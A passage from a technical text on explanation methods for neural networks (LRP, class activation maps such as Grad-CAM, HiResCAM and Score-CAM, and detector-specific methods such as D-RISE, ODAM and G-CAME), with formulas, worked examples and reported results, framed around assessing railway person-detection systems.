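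This record contains only the values needed to compute the gradient. For a sum $c = a + b$, the gradient is 1 whatever the inputs were, so the software does not store $a$ and $b$, and LRP cannot compute their shares. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which its developers call a promise, postpones the division, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that did store its values. It uses these to recalculate $a$ and $b$, then carries out the postponed steps. Skip connections can produce a deadlock, in which two branches wait for each other. The algorithm has to break its normal order to resolve it.

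Lee and Millan Arias checked fifteen architectures for image, sound and text, and found rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in their graphs, or 99.92%. They measured faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the network computed, on only four models. On the vision transformer, DynamicLRP scored 1.46 in the blurring test, the same as AttnLRP, as expected, since they had tuned it to imitate AttnLRP's settings. DynamicLRP was faster, processing 9.7 images per second compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but it needed 1.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.96.

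On VGG-16, it scored 1.77, against 1.69 for the LRP in Zennit, an established library. The gain came from the lowest-ranked pixels. Removing the most relevant pixels first lowered the output slightly more with Zennit's ranking. The paper's text and table captions pair the two image collections with the networks differently, so the figures are hard to reproduce exactly. On question answering, the word fragment with the highest relevance was within the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for one language model and 95.1% for the other. ICLR 2026 lists a revised version of *Always Keep Your Promises* with a new subtitle.

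The wide coverage is attractive for camera-based safety systems because developers change architectures often and would not have to write new rules each time. But having a rule for every operation only ensures that the software produces a map, and none of the fifteen architectures is an object detector.

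## How class activation maps work

A class activation map is usually computed at the last convolutional layer, whereas LRP carries the score back through every layer to the pixels. The method multiplies each of that convolutional layer's feature maps by a weight for the chosen class, adds them up, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The heatmap is coarse, but the method needs no propagation rules.

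Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on these methods and give their common form:

$$L^c = h\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Here $A^k$ is feature map number $k$, $\alpha_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $h$ is usually a ReLU. The methods differ mostly in how they obtain the weights.

### The original CAM

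Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. A single fully connected layer then multiplies these means by class weights $w_k^c$ and adds the products to get the logit $S_c$. If each feature map has $Z$ cells, and the bias is zero, as Zhou and colleagues set it, then

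$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k \right)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference. Adding over the feature maps first gives

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^c, \qquad M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map, and its mean is the score. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum, so in their paper the cells add up to the score.)

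Take two feature maps with four cells each, and class weights of 2 and $-1$:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^c = 2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The means of the feature maps are 1 and 0.5, so the score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. The mean of the class activation map is also 1.5. Its top left cell raised the score and its bottom right cell lowered it.

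The map accounts exactly for this last step of the network, but it does not show what the features are or which pixels activate them.

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. To adapt three well-known classifiers, Zhou and colleagues removed their last layers, added a new convolutional layer and the pooling, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The share of images whose highest-scoring class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. If a developer adapts an existing network this way, the maps describe the retrained version and provide little information about the original. Many later classifiers, such as ResNet and DenseNet, already have the required final layers, so CAM applies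 to them without changes.

Zhou and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. They kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Their best network, trained without boxes, failed to locate the object within its five best guesses in 37.1% of test images. Of the networks trained with boxes, AlexNet failed in 34.2% and GoogLeNet in 26.7%. So the maps usually lie on or near the object, at least in photographs where the object is large.

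### Grad-CAM

VGG in its original form has several fully connected layers after the last feature maps, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with a gradient. For every cell of feature map $k$, they compute how fast the logit would change with that cell's activation, and they average these rates over the map:

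$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

Grad-CAM works for any convolutional network without retraining. It can explain any scalar output that has a gradient with respect to the feature maps, such as a class score or the probability of a caption.

In a network with the architecture that CAM requires, the two methods agree up to a constant and the ReLU. There the logit is $\sum_k w_k^c \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$, so its gradient with respect to any cell of feature map $k$ is $w_k^c / Z$. This is the same for every cell, so averaging changes nothing, and

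$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w_k^c A^k \right) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(M^c)$$

In the example, the gradients are $2/4 = 0.5$ and $-1/4 = -0.25$. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left cell and $-0.5$ in the bottom right, which still adds up to the score of 1.5. The ReLU then leaves

$$L^c = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the evidence against the class disappears.

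Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the image. Without the ReLU, the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%, which is a good reason to use it when the aim is to find the object. An assessor, however, also needs to know what lowers the score. If a reflective vest lowers the "person" score, the safety case should mention it, but a Grad-CAM map would show nothing there. To show such regions, Selvaraju and colleagues offer a second map, which reverses the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the example, this map has 0.5 in the bottom right cell and zeros elsewhere.

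Software usually rescales each map so that its values run from 0 to 1. A map showing weak evidence for a class then looks the same as one showing strong evidence, unless the developer reports the values before rescaling.

Grad-CAM has helped to uncover a real shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search. It did well on other photographs from the same search, but its accuracy fell to 82% in a further test. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. They confirmed this by checking the search results and retraining the network. In the results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained network reached 90%.

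### When averaging misleads

In VGG, the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each cell of each feature map. A feature can then count for a class in one place and against it in another, and Grad-CAM's average mixes the two. Suppose a feature map and its gradient are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

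The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives this feature map a weight of 0 and the heatmap is blank, even though the top left cell contributed $1 \cdot 3 = 3$ to the score.

Grad-CAM can also produce the opposite error, highlighting a cell that contributed nothing. If the gradient is 4 in the bottom right cell and 0 elsewhere, the average gradient is 1, so the activation of 3 in the top left appears as a 3 in the map even though the gradient there is 0.

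Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$L_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} A_{ij}^k$$

It gives 3 in the top left cell in the first case and 0 everywhere in the second, which is correct both times.

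Draelos and Carin prove that the values in a HiResCAM map add up to the class score, apart from the bias, if a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. The logit is then $S_c = \sum_{k,i,j} w_{ij}^{k} A_{ij}^k + b$, and the gradient with respect to each activation $A_{ij}^k$ is its weight $w_{ij}^k$. With global average pooling, the gradient is constant across each feature map, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map after rescaling, if they treat negative values the same way. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG.

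Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on Pascal VOC 2012 photographs, using a ResNet and a DenseNet without the pooling step. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used is exactly zero, but this restates the proof, because they define those locations by the same product. In their more informative survey, crowd workers judged which map in each of 250 pairs from the ResNet was larger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object. For "person", workers found Grad-CAM more focused in 65% of answers and HiResCAM in 22%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the outlines of people better, with an average IoU of 29.4% against 23.5%.

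Grad-CAM's map looked more convincing than HiResCAM's but misrepresented the network's calculation. Grad-CAM made the opposite error in chest scans, suggesting that a network had based its findings about the lungs on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. An engineer relying on Grad-CAM could therefore accept a network that uses the background or reject one that doesn't.

### Grad-CAM++ and several people in one image

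In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) address a different weakness. When a photograph contains several objects of the same class, Grad-CAM often highlights only one of them. Their example is an imaginary detector whose feature maps each have 80 cells. Parts of the object activate 15 cells in one feature map, 4 in another and 2 in a third. Each active cell has an activation and a gradient of 1, and all other values are 0. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts appear fainter even though each of their cells matters just as much. On a railway, the smaller part could be a second track worker who is further away.

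Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right), \qquad Y_c = e^{S_c}$$

Writing $g_{ij}^k$ for the gradient of the logit, $\partial S_c / \partial A_{ij}^k$, the coefficients are

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{(g_{ij}^k)^2}{2 (g_{ij}^k)^2 + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k (g_{ij}^k)^3} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}^k \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k}$$

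Cells with positive gradients have smaller coefficients in feature maps with larger total activation. In the imaginary detector, these coefficients are 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4, and the three weights are 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50 times a common factor, so the small parts remain visible.

The formula hardly does this in real networks. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, calculated the coefficients in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For a typical image, the term added to the 2 in the denominator was mostly between $-0.2$ and $0.15$, and the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. They found the same pattern over 10,000 images. When all the coefficients are near one half, the weight is about half the sum of the positive gradients. The imaginary detector's weights would then be in a ratio of about 15 to 4 to 2, as they were under Grad-CAM.

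Lerma and Lucas also reject the derivation because it treats the coefficients as constants when differentiating, even though the coefficients depend on the activations. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$.

They also object that the denominator can approach zero, and they found coefficients with magnitudes above a million. This should matter little when the activations come after a ReLU, because the denominator can then approach zero only if the gradient is negative, and the formula multiplies the coefficients of negative gradients by zero.

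Grad-CAM++ scores better than Grad-CAM in some tests. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied photographs by their heatmaps, so that only the highlighted parts stayed bright, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ImageNet it fell by 36.8% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 46.6% with Grad-CAM. Lerma and Lucas attribute the difference to the use of positive gradients alone, and report that Grad-CAM with the same change does about as well in most cases. With this change, however, a feature that counts against the class everywhere gets a weight of zero, so it no longer reduces the map even where it outweighed the evidence for the class.

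### Score-CAM, a variant without gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change. If a neuron has already reached the flat part of its response, the gradient can be near zero even though the network depends on that neuron. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason to avoid gradients. The paper also reports that Grad-CAM gave high weights to some feature maps that marked regions which contributed little to the score. In its example of three maps, the one with the highest weight raised the score least.

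Score-CAM measures the effect directly:

1. Enlarge feature map $A^k$ to the size of the image $X$ and rescale its values to between 0 and 1. The result is a mask $H^k$.
2. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens everything outside the region where the feature is active.
3. Run the network on the masked image and compare its score with that for a baseline image $X_b$, such as a black one.
4. Turn the differences into weights with a softmax, and combine the feature maps as before.

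$$C_k = f_c(X \circ H^k) - f_c(X_b), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{e^{C_k}}{\sum_m e^{C_m}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's score for the class, and $\circ$ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel.

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps, so one heatmap takes 512 runs of the network on masked images. That is acceptable for examining a few hundred failures, but not for producing heatmaps on board a moving train.

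The softmax's outputs are always positive, so a feature map that lowers the score still gets a positive weight. If the masks from the two feature maps in the first example changed the score by $+2$ and $-1$, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05. The bottom right cell, which was $-2$ in the original CAM, would be about $+0.1$, so evidence against the class would appear as weak evidence for it.

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking out the half of the pixels with the lowest values in the map. Confidence fell by an average of 31.5%, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++. The margin is large, but a different kind of test would provide stronger evidence, because this one closely resembles the procedure that sets Score-CAM's weights. Both mask the image and measure the resulting score.

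### Cells, pixels and distant people

All these maps have the resolution of the layer they come from. VGG takes images 224 pixels wide, and its last convolutional layer produces maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell is 16 pixels wide. In a network that ends with 7 by 7 cells, each is 32 pixels wide. The smooth colours of the heatmap come from interpolation between cells and add no detail.

The coarse resolution of a class activation map is a serious limit for a train. If a camera image is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a person 1.8 metres tall appears 20 pixels high at 50 metres and 5 pixels high at 200 metres. If the network halves the resolution five times, each cell of the map is 32 image pixels wide, which corresponds to more than 11 metres at a distance of 200 metres. One cell can contain the person, the track and the barrier of a level crossing, and no weighting of the feature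 maps can separate them. A longer lens or a cropped image makes the person larger, but the engineer must still check that the person covers several cells before interpreting the map.

The map's coarseness also affects nearby thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, and the outlines missed the thin frames of bicycles. To add detail, they multiplied the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin cite evidence that Guided Grad-CAM results can look convincing even when the network's weights are random.

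Zhou and colleagues increased the maps' resolution somewhat by removing layers from the network. Their modified GoogLeNet, with 14 by 14 cells, located objects better than the original, which had 7 by 7. The localization error for the best guess fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, but the modified network classified images less accurately.

A class activation map can also highlight the wrong place, because enlarging it assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. *FAME* (2026) traced which pixels influence individual cells of a 7 by 7 map and found that these areas were neither uniform nor local. In two deep face recognition networks, pixels in the middle of the face influenced cells in the top row. A bright cell over a person on the track may therefore be partly due to the barrier beside them. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers positions in the feature map, not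 in the photograph.

### Choosing a layer

Earlier layers have smaller cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps for AlexNet and VGG-16 became progressively worse at earlier layers. The features in those layers are edges and textures, which occur all over the image. Grad-CAM gives each feature one weight, so a vertical edge on a signal post gets the same weight as one on a person's leg. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and more strongly where the network reduced its resolution.

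LayerCAM, which Eshghi and colleagues include in their review, deals with this by giving every cell its own weight, namely its gradient if positive and zero otherwise:

$$L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right) A_{ij}^k \right)$$

LayerCAM resembles HiResCAM without the negative gradients. It can draw finer detail from earlier layers, but Eshghi and colleagues warn that higher-resolution methods can amplify noise if they are not specific enough to the class. Developers who choose the layer after seeing the maps may also prefer the one whose map best fits the object. A safety case should therefore fix the layer beforehand, as well as the LRP rule.

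### Newer variants and vision transformers

Recent variants often change what a map explains. Finer-CAM, another method in the review, explains why one class scores higher than a similar class. This is the same idea as contrastive LRP, with the same drawback. *CE-FAM* (2025) extends Grad-CAM from classes to concepts. It still adds up weighted feature maps, but the result marks the region of a concept, such as a wheel or a striped texture. For the level crossing, separate maps for "barrier" and "person" would be more useful than one bright patch covering both.

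Vision transformers represent each image patch by a list of numbers called a token, rather than producing convolutional feature maps. With 16-by-16-pixel patches, a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 14 by 14 tokens. Engineers can arrange the tokens in a grid and treat the values at each list position as a feature map, so the Grad-CAM formula applies unchanged. The grid cells are no smaller than those of VGG.

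Many vision transformers calculate the class scores from an extra class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. After the last attention step, the patch tokens no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a map computed there is also zero. The engineer has to compute the map at an earlier point in the network.

Position is an even less reliable guide to where information came from in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network, because attention can move information between any two patches in a single step. A token at a person's position may therefore contain information about the whole scene.

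Other methods use the attention itself, such as TS-CAM, which uses attention from the class token to the patches. Eshghi and colleagues caution that attention weights alone are not an explanation, since information also reaches later layers through skip connections. They list three problems that remain difficult for token-based maps: making them class-specific, keeping them off the background, and matching tokens to pixels. Relevance propagation methods such as AttnLRP are an alternative.

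### LRP and CAM side by side

Class activation maps are closely related to LRP. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 assigns each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times its gradient. HiResCAM computes this product at one layer and sums it over the feature maps, so it is LRP-0 stopped at that layer. In a network with global average pooling and no bias, the original CAM divided by the number of cells in the map is also LRP-0 at the last convolutional layer.

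LRP has finer resolution than CAM because it continues down to the pixels, but this also adds noise and requires more choices of rule. The table compares LRP with the two most common forms of CAM.

| | LRP | CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | Weights and activations of all layers, and a rule for each operation | Last feature maps and class weights, in a network with global average pooling | Feature maps of one layer and the gradient of the score |
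| Cost per map | One forward and one full backward pass | One forward pass | One forward and one partial backward pass |
| Resolution | Single pixels | Cells of the last convolutional layer, often 16 or 32 pixels wide | Cells of the chosen layer |
| Sign of evidence | For and against, except under rules such as z-plus | For and against | Only for, because of the ReLU |
| Conservation | Pixels add up to the score, approximately and depending on the rule | Mean of the map equals the score, apart from the bias | None in general |

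## Adapting both methods from image classifiers to object detectors

LRP and class activation maps each explain a single output number. A classifier has one such number per class, so the choice is easy. A detector selects its final boxes from a much longer list of candidates. YOLOX, a 2021 member of the YOLO family, produces one candidate for every cell of three grids. For an image 640 pixels wide and high, the grids have 80, 40 and 20 cells per side, which gives 8,400 candidates. Each candidate has four coordinates, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and one score per class. COCO, the dataset of everyday photographs used in most of this research, has 80 classes, so an engineer who wants a heatmap must pick one of 714,000 numbers to explain.

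### Choosing the box and the number

The heatmap usually explains the class score of the candidate that became the final box. But YOLO detectors get the confidence by multiplying this score by the objectness, an estimate of whether the box contains an object, and either factor can fail on its own. A confidence of 0.18 might come from an objectness of 0.2 and a "person" score of 0.9, or from an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.2. A heatmap of the class score helps with the second case but misses the low objectness in the first.

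Each coordinate of a bounding box needs its own heatmap, which matters for safety if the train uses the lower edge of the box to estimate how far away a person is. The engineer should explain the raw offset that the network predicts rather than the final position in pixels, because most of a position such as 412 pixels comes from the location of the grid cell, which doesn't depend on the photograph.

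In *ODAM*, Zhao and Chan (2023) computed such maps for FCOS, a detector that predicts the distances from a point to the four edges of the box. The class score depended mostly on the centre of the object, while the predicted distances depended mostly on its extremities. In one photograph, the box around a surfboard extended too far to the right, and the map for the right edge highlighted a person's leg. A ReLU removes negative values from these maps, so they show only what enlarged the box. To see what shrank it, the engineer has to reverse the sign of the gradient.

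Neither method covers non-maximum suppression. A slight change in a score either has no effect or changes which box is kept, so there is no useful gradient to follow. The software has to record which raw candidate each final box came from and start the explanation there. The resulting map explains the candidate's score but not why it was kept. If two track workers overlap and the procedure deletes the box around one of them, the other's heatmap won't show the deletion, and the engineer has to check the list of boxes and their IoU values.

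### Two pedestrians, one heatmap

Suppose a photograph shows one pedestrian near the camera and another far away. To keep the arithmetic short, let the detector have a single feature map that responds to people, with one row of four cells. The near pedestrian is in the first cell and the distant one in the last:

$$A = (4, 0, 0, 2)$$

Each cell has one candidate box, whose "person" score is the activation in that cell. The near pedestrian scores 4 and the distant one 2.

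To explain the distant pedestrian's score, Grad-CAM takes the score's gradient, $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, averages it to $1/4$, and multiplies the whole feature map by this average. The result is $(1, 0, 0, 0.5)$, which is brightest on the wrong person. The near pedestrian's score gives the same map. The sum of all four scores also gives this map after the software rescales the values to between 0 and 1. The two pedestrians' scores differ only in which position of the feature map they depend on, and averaging the gradient discards that information.

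Real detectors have hundreds of feature maps and often several layers after them, so the heatmaps for two people are not identical, but the problem remains. Zhao and Chan showed participants heatmaps from crowded scenes and asked them to draw a box around the person the detector had found. With Grad-CAM, participants chose the correct person in 14% of cases. In a safety case, a heatmap for a distant track worker could look convincing only because a nearer worker is in the same picture.

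### D-RISE: masking the image

*Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map* (2025) sorts methods for explaining detectors into three families, based on image perturbation, activation maps and gradients. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues introduced D-RISE, the perturbation method usually used for comparison, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). D-RISE needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so an assessor can use it on a supplier's network without seeing the weights.

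1. Describe the detection to be explained by a target: its box, its class and an objectness of 1.
2. Switch the cells of a 16-by-16 grid on or off at random, enlarge the grid to the size of the image, shift it a little, and multiply the image by this mask.
3. Run the detector on the masked image, compare every candidate with the target, and keep the highest similarity as the mask's weight.
4. Repeat this with 5,000 masks and add them up, each multiplied by its weight.

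Pixels that were usually visible when the detection survived end up with high values. The similarity between the target $t$ and a candidate $j$ is a product:

$$s(t, j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t \rVert \lVert P_j \rVert} \cdot O_j$$

$L$ is the box, $P$ is the list of class probabilities, and $O$ is the objectness. A candidate with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.36. The similarity is the product of these three factors, so one low factor makes it low.

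The method is slow. Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The method also explains each detection as a whole, so it cannot separate the reasons for the label from the reasons for the position of a bounding box edge.

To check that D-RISE can find a shortcut, Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on photographs in which they had added a coloured dot at a top corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign. When they moved the dot, YOLOv3 detected a hydrant where there was only background, and the heatmap highlighted the dot.

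D-RISE can fail on a detector that detects only people. Zhao and Chan measured how often the brightest point of the map lay inside the correct box. For D-RISE, the figure fell from 82.6% on COCO to 1.5% on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs with "person" as its only class. They attribute the drop to the class probabilities, which carry little information when there are few classes. If $P$ has a single entry, the class similarity is 1 whatever the network's confidence. Without an objectness score, the overall similarity then depends only on the IoU, and a candidate with very low confidence in the right place counts as much as a confident detection.

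### Activation maps for a single box

ODAM, the method that Zhao and Chan propose, keeps the location that Grad-CAM averages away. For a chosen output $Y$, it smooths the gradient locally and multiplies it cell by cell with the activations:

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \Phi\left( \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k} \right) \circ A^k \right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the size of the predicted object. Without the blur, this would be HiResCAM followed by a ReLU.

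In the example with two pedestrians, if the blur gives half of each gradient value to its own cell and a quarter to each neighbouring cell, the gradient for the distant pedestrian becomes $(0, 0, 0.25, 0.5)$ and the map becomes $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, so only the distant pedestrian is highlighted. If the two stand side by side, with $A = (4, 2, 0, 0)$, the map for the second pedestrian is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and half of it lies on the first. The blur makes maps less noisy, but it can also highlight objects next to the one being explained.

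Zhao and Chan tested ODAM on FCOS, using only objects the detector had located well, with an IoU above 0.9. On COCO, 73.1% of the heatmap's total value lay inside the object's box, compared with 17.4% for D-RISE and 20.7% for Grad-CAM. They also removed pixels in order of importance and recorded how the detector's confidence fell. The area under the confidence curve (lower is better) was almost equal for ODAM and D-RISE, at 72.7 and 73.4, and much higher for Grad-CAM, at 92.8. When they added pixels to an empty image, ODAM did clearly better than D-RISE, scoring 50.3 against 43.4. In the crowd experiment, people identified the right person in 94% of cases with ODAM and 61% with D-RISE. One ODAM map takes about two milliseconds.

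In dense crowds, heatmaps still leak onto other people. Of the heatmap value that fell on any person in CrowdHuman, 56.9% was in the boxes of people other than the one being explained, though overlapping boxes account for part of this. Zhao and Chan therefore added two terms to the training loss that reward similar heatmaps for boxes on the same object and different heatmaps for different objects. This reduced the share to 51.3%, but the maps did somewhat worse in the tests of adding and removing pixels. They point out that a heatmap that separates objects perfectly cannot show that the detector used the surroundings. Training a network to produce tidy heatmaps also makes them less useful to an assessor as independent evidence.

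The same training does help with non-maximum suppression. Zhao and Chan have the procedure compare heatmaps as well as boxes. If two boxes overlap strongly but the correlation between their heatmaps is at most 0.2, it keeps both. If they overlap little but the correlation exceeds 0.8, it treats them as duplicates. Among people whose boxes overlap heavily with someone else's, the share detected rose from 61.6% to 75.1% with FCOS and from 64.2% to 68.2% with Faster R-CNN. This is a real gain for detecting track workers who stand close together, and it adds 0.06 seconds per image to FCOS's running time.

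*G-CAME* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) separates objects by applying a Gaussian mask to Grad-CAM's weighted feature maps. It finds the cell that produced the chosen box and multiplies every feature map by a mask centred on that cell. In YOLOX, the gradient at the chosen layer is non-zero in only one cell, which becomes the centre. In Faster R-CNN, it is non-zero in several cells, and G-CAME uses the one with the highest gradient.

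G-CAME's mask prevents nearby objects from interfering with its maps, which *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, counts as an advantage. But the mask does this even when the network relied on those objects. If the detector found a person because of a barrier three metres away, the mask would darken the barrier in the map. G-CAME is therefore badly suited to looking for shortcuts of this kind.

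G-CAME's test results fit this objection. On the 5,000 COCO validation images with YOLOX, the brightest point of its map lay in the right box in 98% of cases, against 86% for D-RISE, and the box contained 67.1% of the map's total value, against 18.4%. A mask centred on the object makes such figures likely. But when Nguyen and colleagues removed the 20% of pixels that each method ranked highest, the detector's confidence fell by 42.3% with D-RISE and by only 36.8% with G-CAME. So D-RISE was better at finding the pixels on which the detection depended, although it took 252 seconds per explanation and G-CAME took less than half a second.

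Nguyen and colleagues also tested tiny objects, whose boxes cover at most 0.5% of the image, or 2,048 pixels in a 640-by-640 image. A person on the track at braking distance would usually be this small. G-CAME placed 26.1% of its heatmap inside these boxes, compared with 0.9% for D-RISE, because a cell in D-RISE's grid is 40 pixels wide and can cover the whole object.

The printed formula for G-CAME also has a sign problem. Nguyen and colleagues separate the feature maps with negative weights and subtract them to account for evidence against the class. These terms are already negative, so subtracting them adds their absolute value, and a feature that lowered the score appears as support for the class. Anyone using the method in a safety case should check how the software handles these terms.

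### Starting relevance at one box

LRP needs less adaptation. The engineer sets the starting relevance of the chosen candidate's output to its class score and that of all other outputs to zero, then propagates as before. In the example with two pedestrians, the distant pedestrian's score of 2 passes entirely to the last cell, and from there to the pixels that influenced that cell. LRP separates the two pedestrians without a blur or a mask, and it can still assign relevance to a barrier if the barrier influenced that cell.

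Separating two classes at the same box is harder, because z-plus maps for different classes look alike in detectors too. Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues, at Meijo University and the car supplier Denso, adapted LRP to SSD in *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector* (2019). SSD assigns class scores and four offsets to each of a fixed set of default boxes at several resolutions. Contrastive relevance propagation produces maps for both the classes and the offsets.

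To explain a class, the contrast works as in contrastive LRP, except that the box stays fixed while the class changes. SSD has a "background" class, so an engineer can contrast "person" with "background" to see why the detector reported anything. For a railway, this is often more useful than a contrast with another object class, because the detector is more likely to overlook a person than to confuse one with a signal post.

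Karasmanoglou, Antonakakis and Zervakis adapted relevance propagation to YOLOv5 in 2022. *BSED* (2023) describes their method as contrastive relevance propagation for YOLO, which limits the attribution to a target object. Instead of a background class, YOLOv5 has an objectness output that indicates whether a box contains an object, so a complete explanation of a detection also needs a map for that output.

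### L-CRP: which concepts, and where

Even a correct heatmap for one box may tell an engineer little. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, observe that heatmaps for detectors tend to resemble the predicted box, which the engineer already knows. Their method, L-CRP, divides the heatmap by learned feature. It applies concept relevance propagation, which restricts LRP to chosen channels inside the network. (Papers abbreviate both this and the contrastive method as CRP.)

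To compute the map for one channel, the method runs LRP down to that channel's layer, sets the relevance of all other channels there to zero, and continues to the pixels. In the small network from the chapter on LRP, the score of 5 gave the hidden neurons relevances of 6 and $-1$. Passed on separately under LRP-0, these produce the maps $(2, 4)$ and $(1, -2)$, which add up to the full map $(3, 2)$. Both inputs appear to support the output in the full map, but the separate maps show that $x_2$ contributed positively through one neuron and negatively through the other.

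Dreyer and colleagues treat every channel as one concept. To interpret a channel, they collect the photographs in which it had the highest relevance and look at what the highlighted parts have in common. For one sheep that YOLOv5 detected, the two most relevant channels in one layer responded to bright fur and to a face with ears sticking out on both sides. The interpretation is a person's guess, and a channel may respond to several unrelated things.

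They applied L-CRP to the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, both trained on COCO, and to two segmentation networks, UNet on the street scenes of CityScapes and DeepLabV3+ on Pascal VOC 2012. Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel instead of predicting boxes, so the relevance starts at 1 for every pixel assigned to the class being explained. In all four networks, they merged batch normalisation into the preceding convolution. For the heatmaps, they mostly used z-plus, with the flat rule in the first layer.

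To test whether the ranking of channels is faithful, they set channels to zero, starting with the most relevant, and measured how far the chosen box's logit fell. They did this for 100 random predictions in about twenty layers per network. The table gives their results for the two detectors. A higher flipping score means a steeper fall, and the last two columns show the share of channels an engineer would have to study to cover 80% of the attribution.

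| Ranking of channels | Flipping, YOLOv5 | Flipping, YOLOv6 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv5 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 2.39 | 1.45 | 35.1% | 22.5% |
| LRP-gamma | 2.02 | 1.34 | 41.5% | 17.8% |
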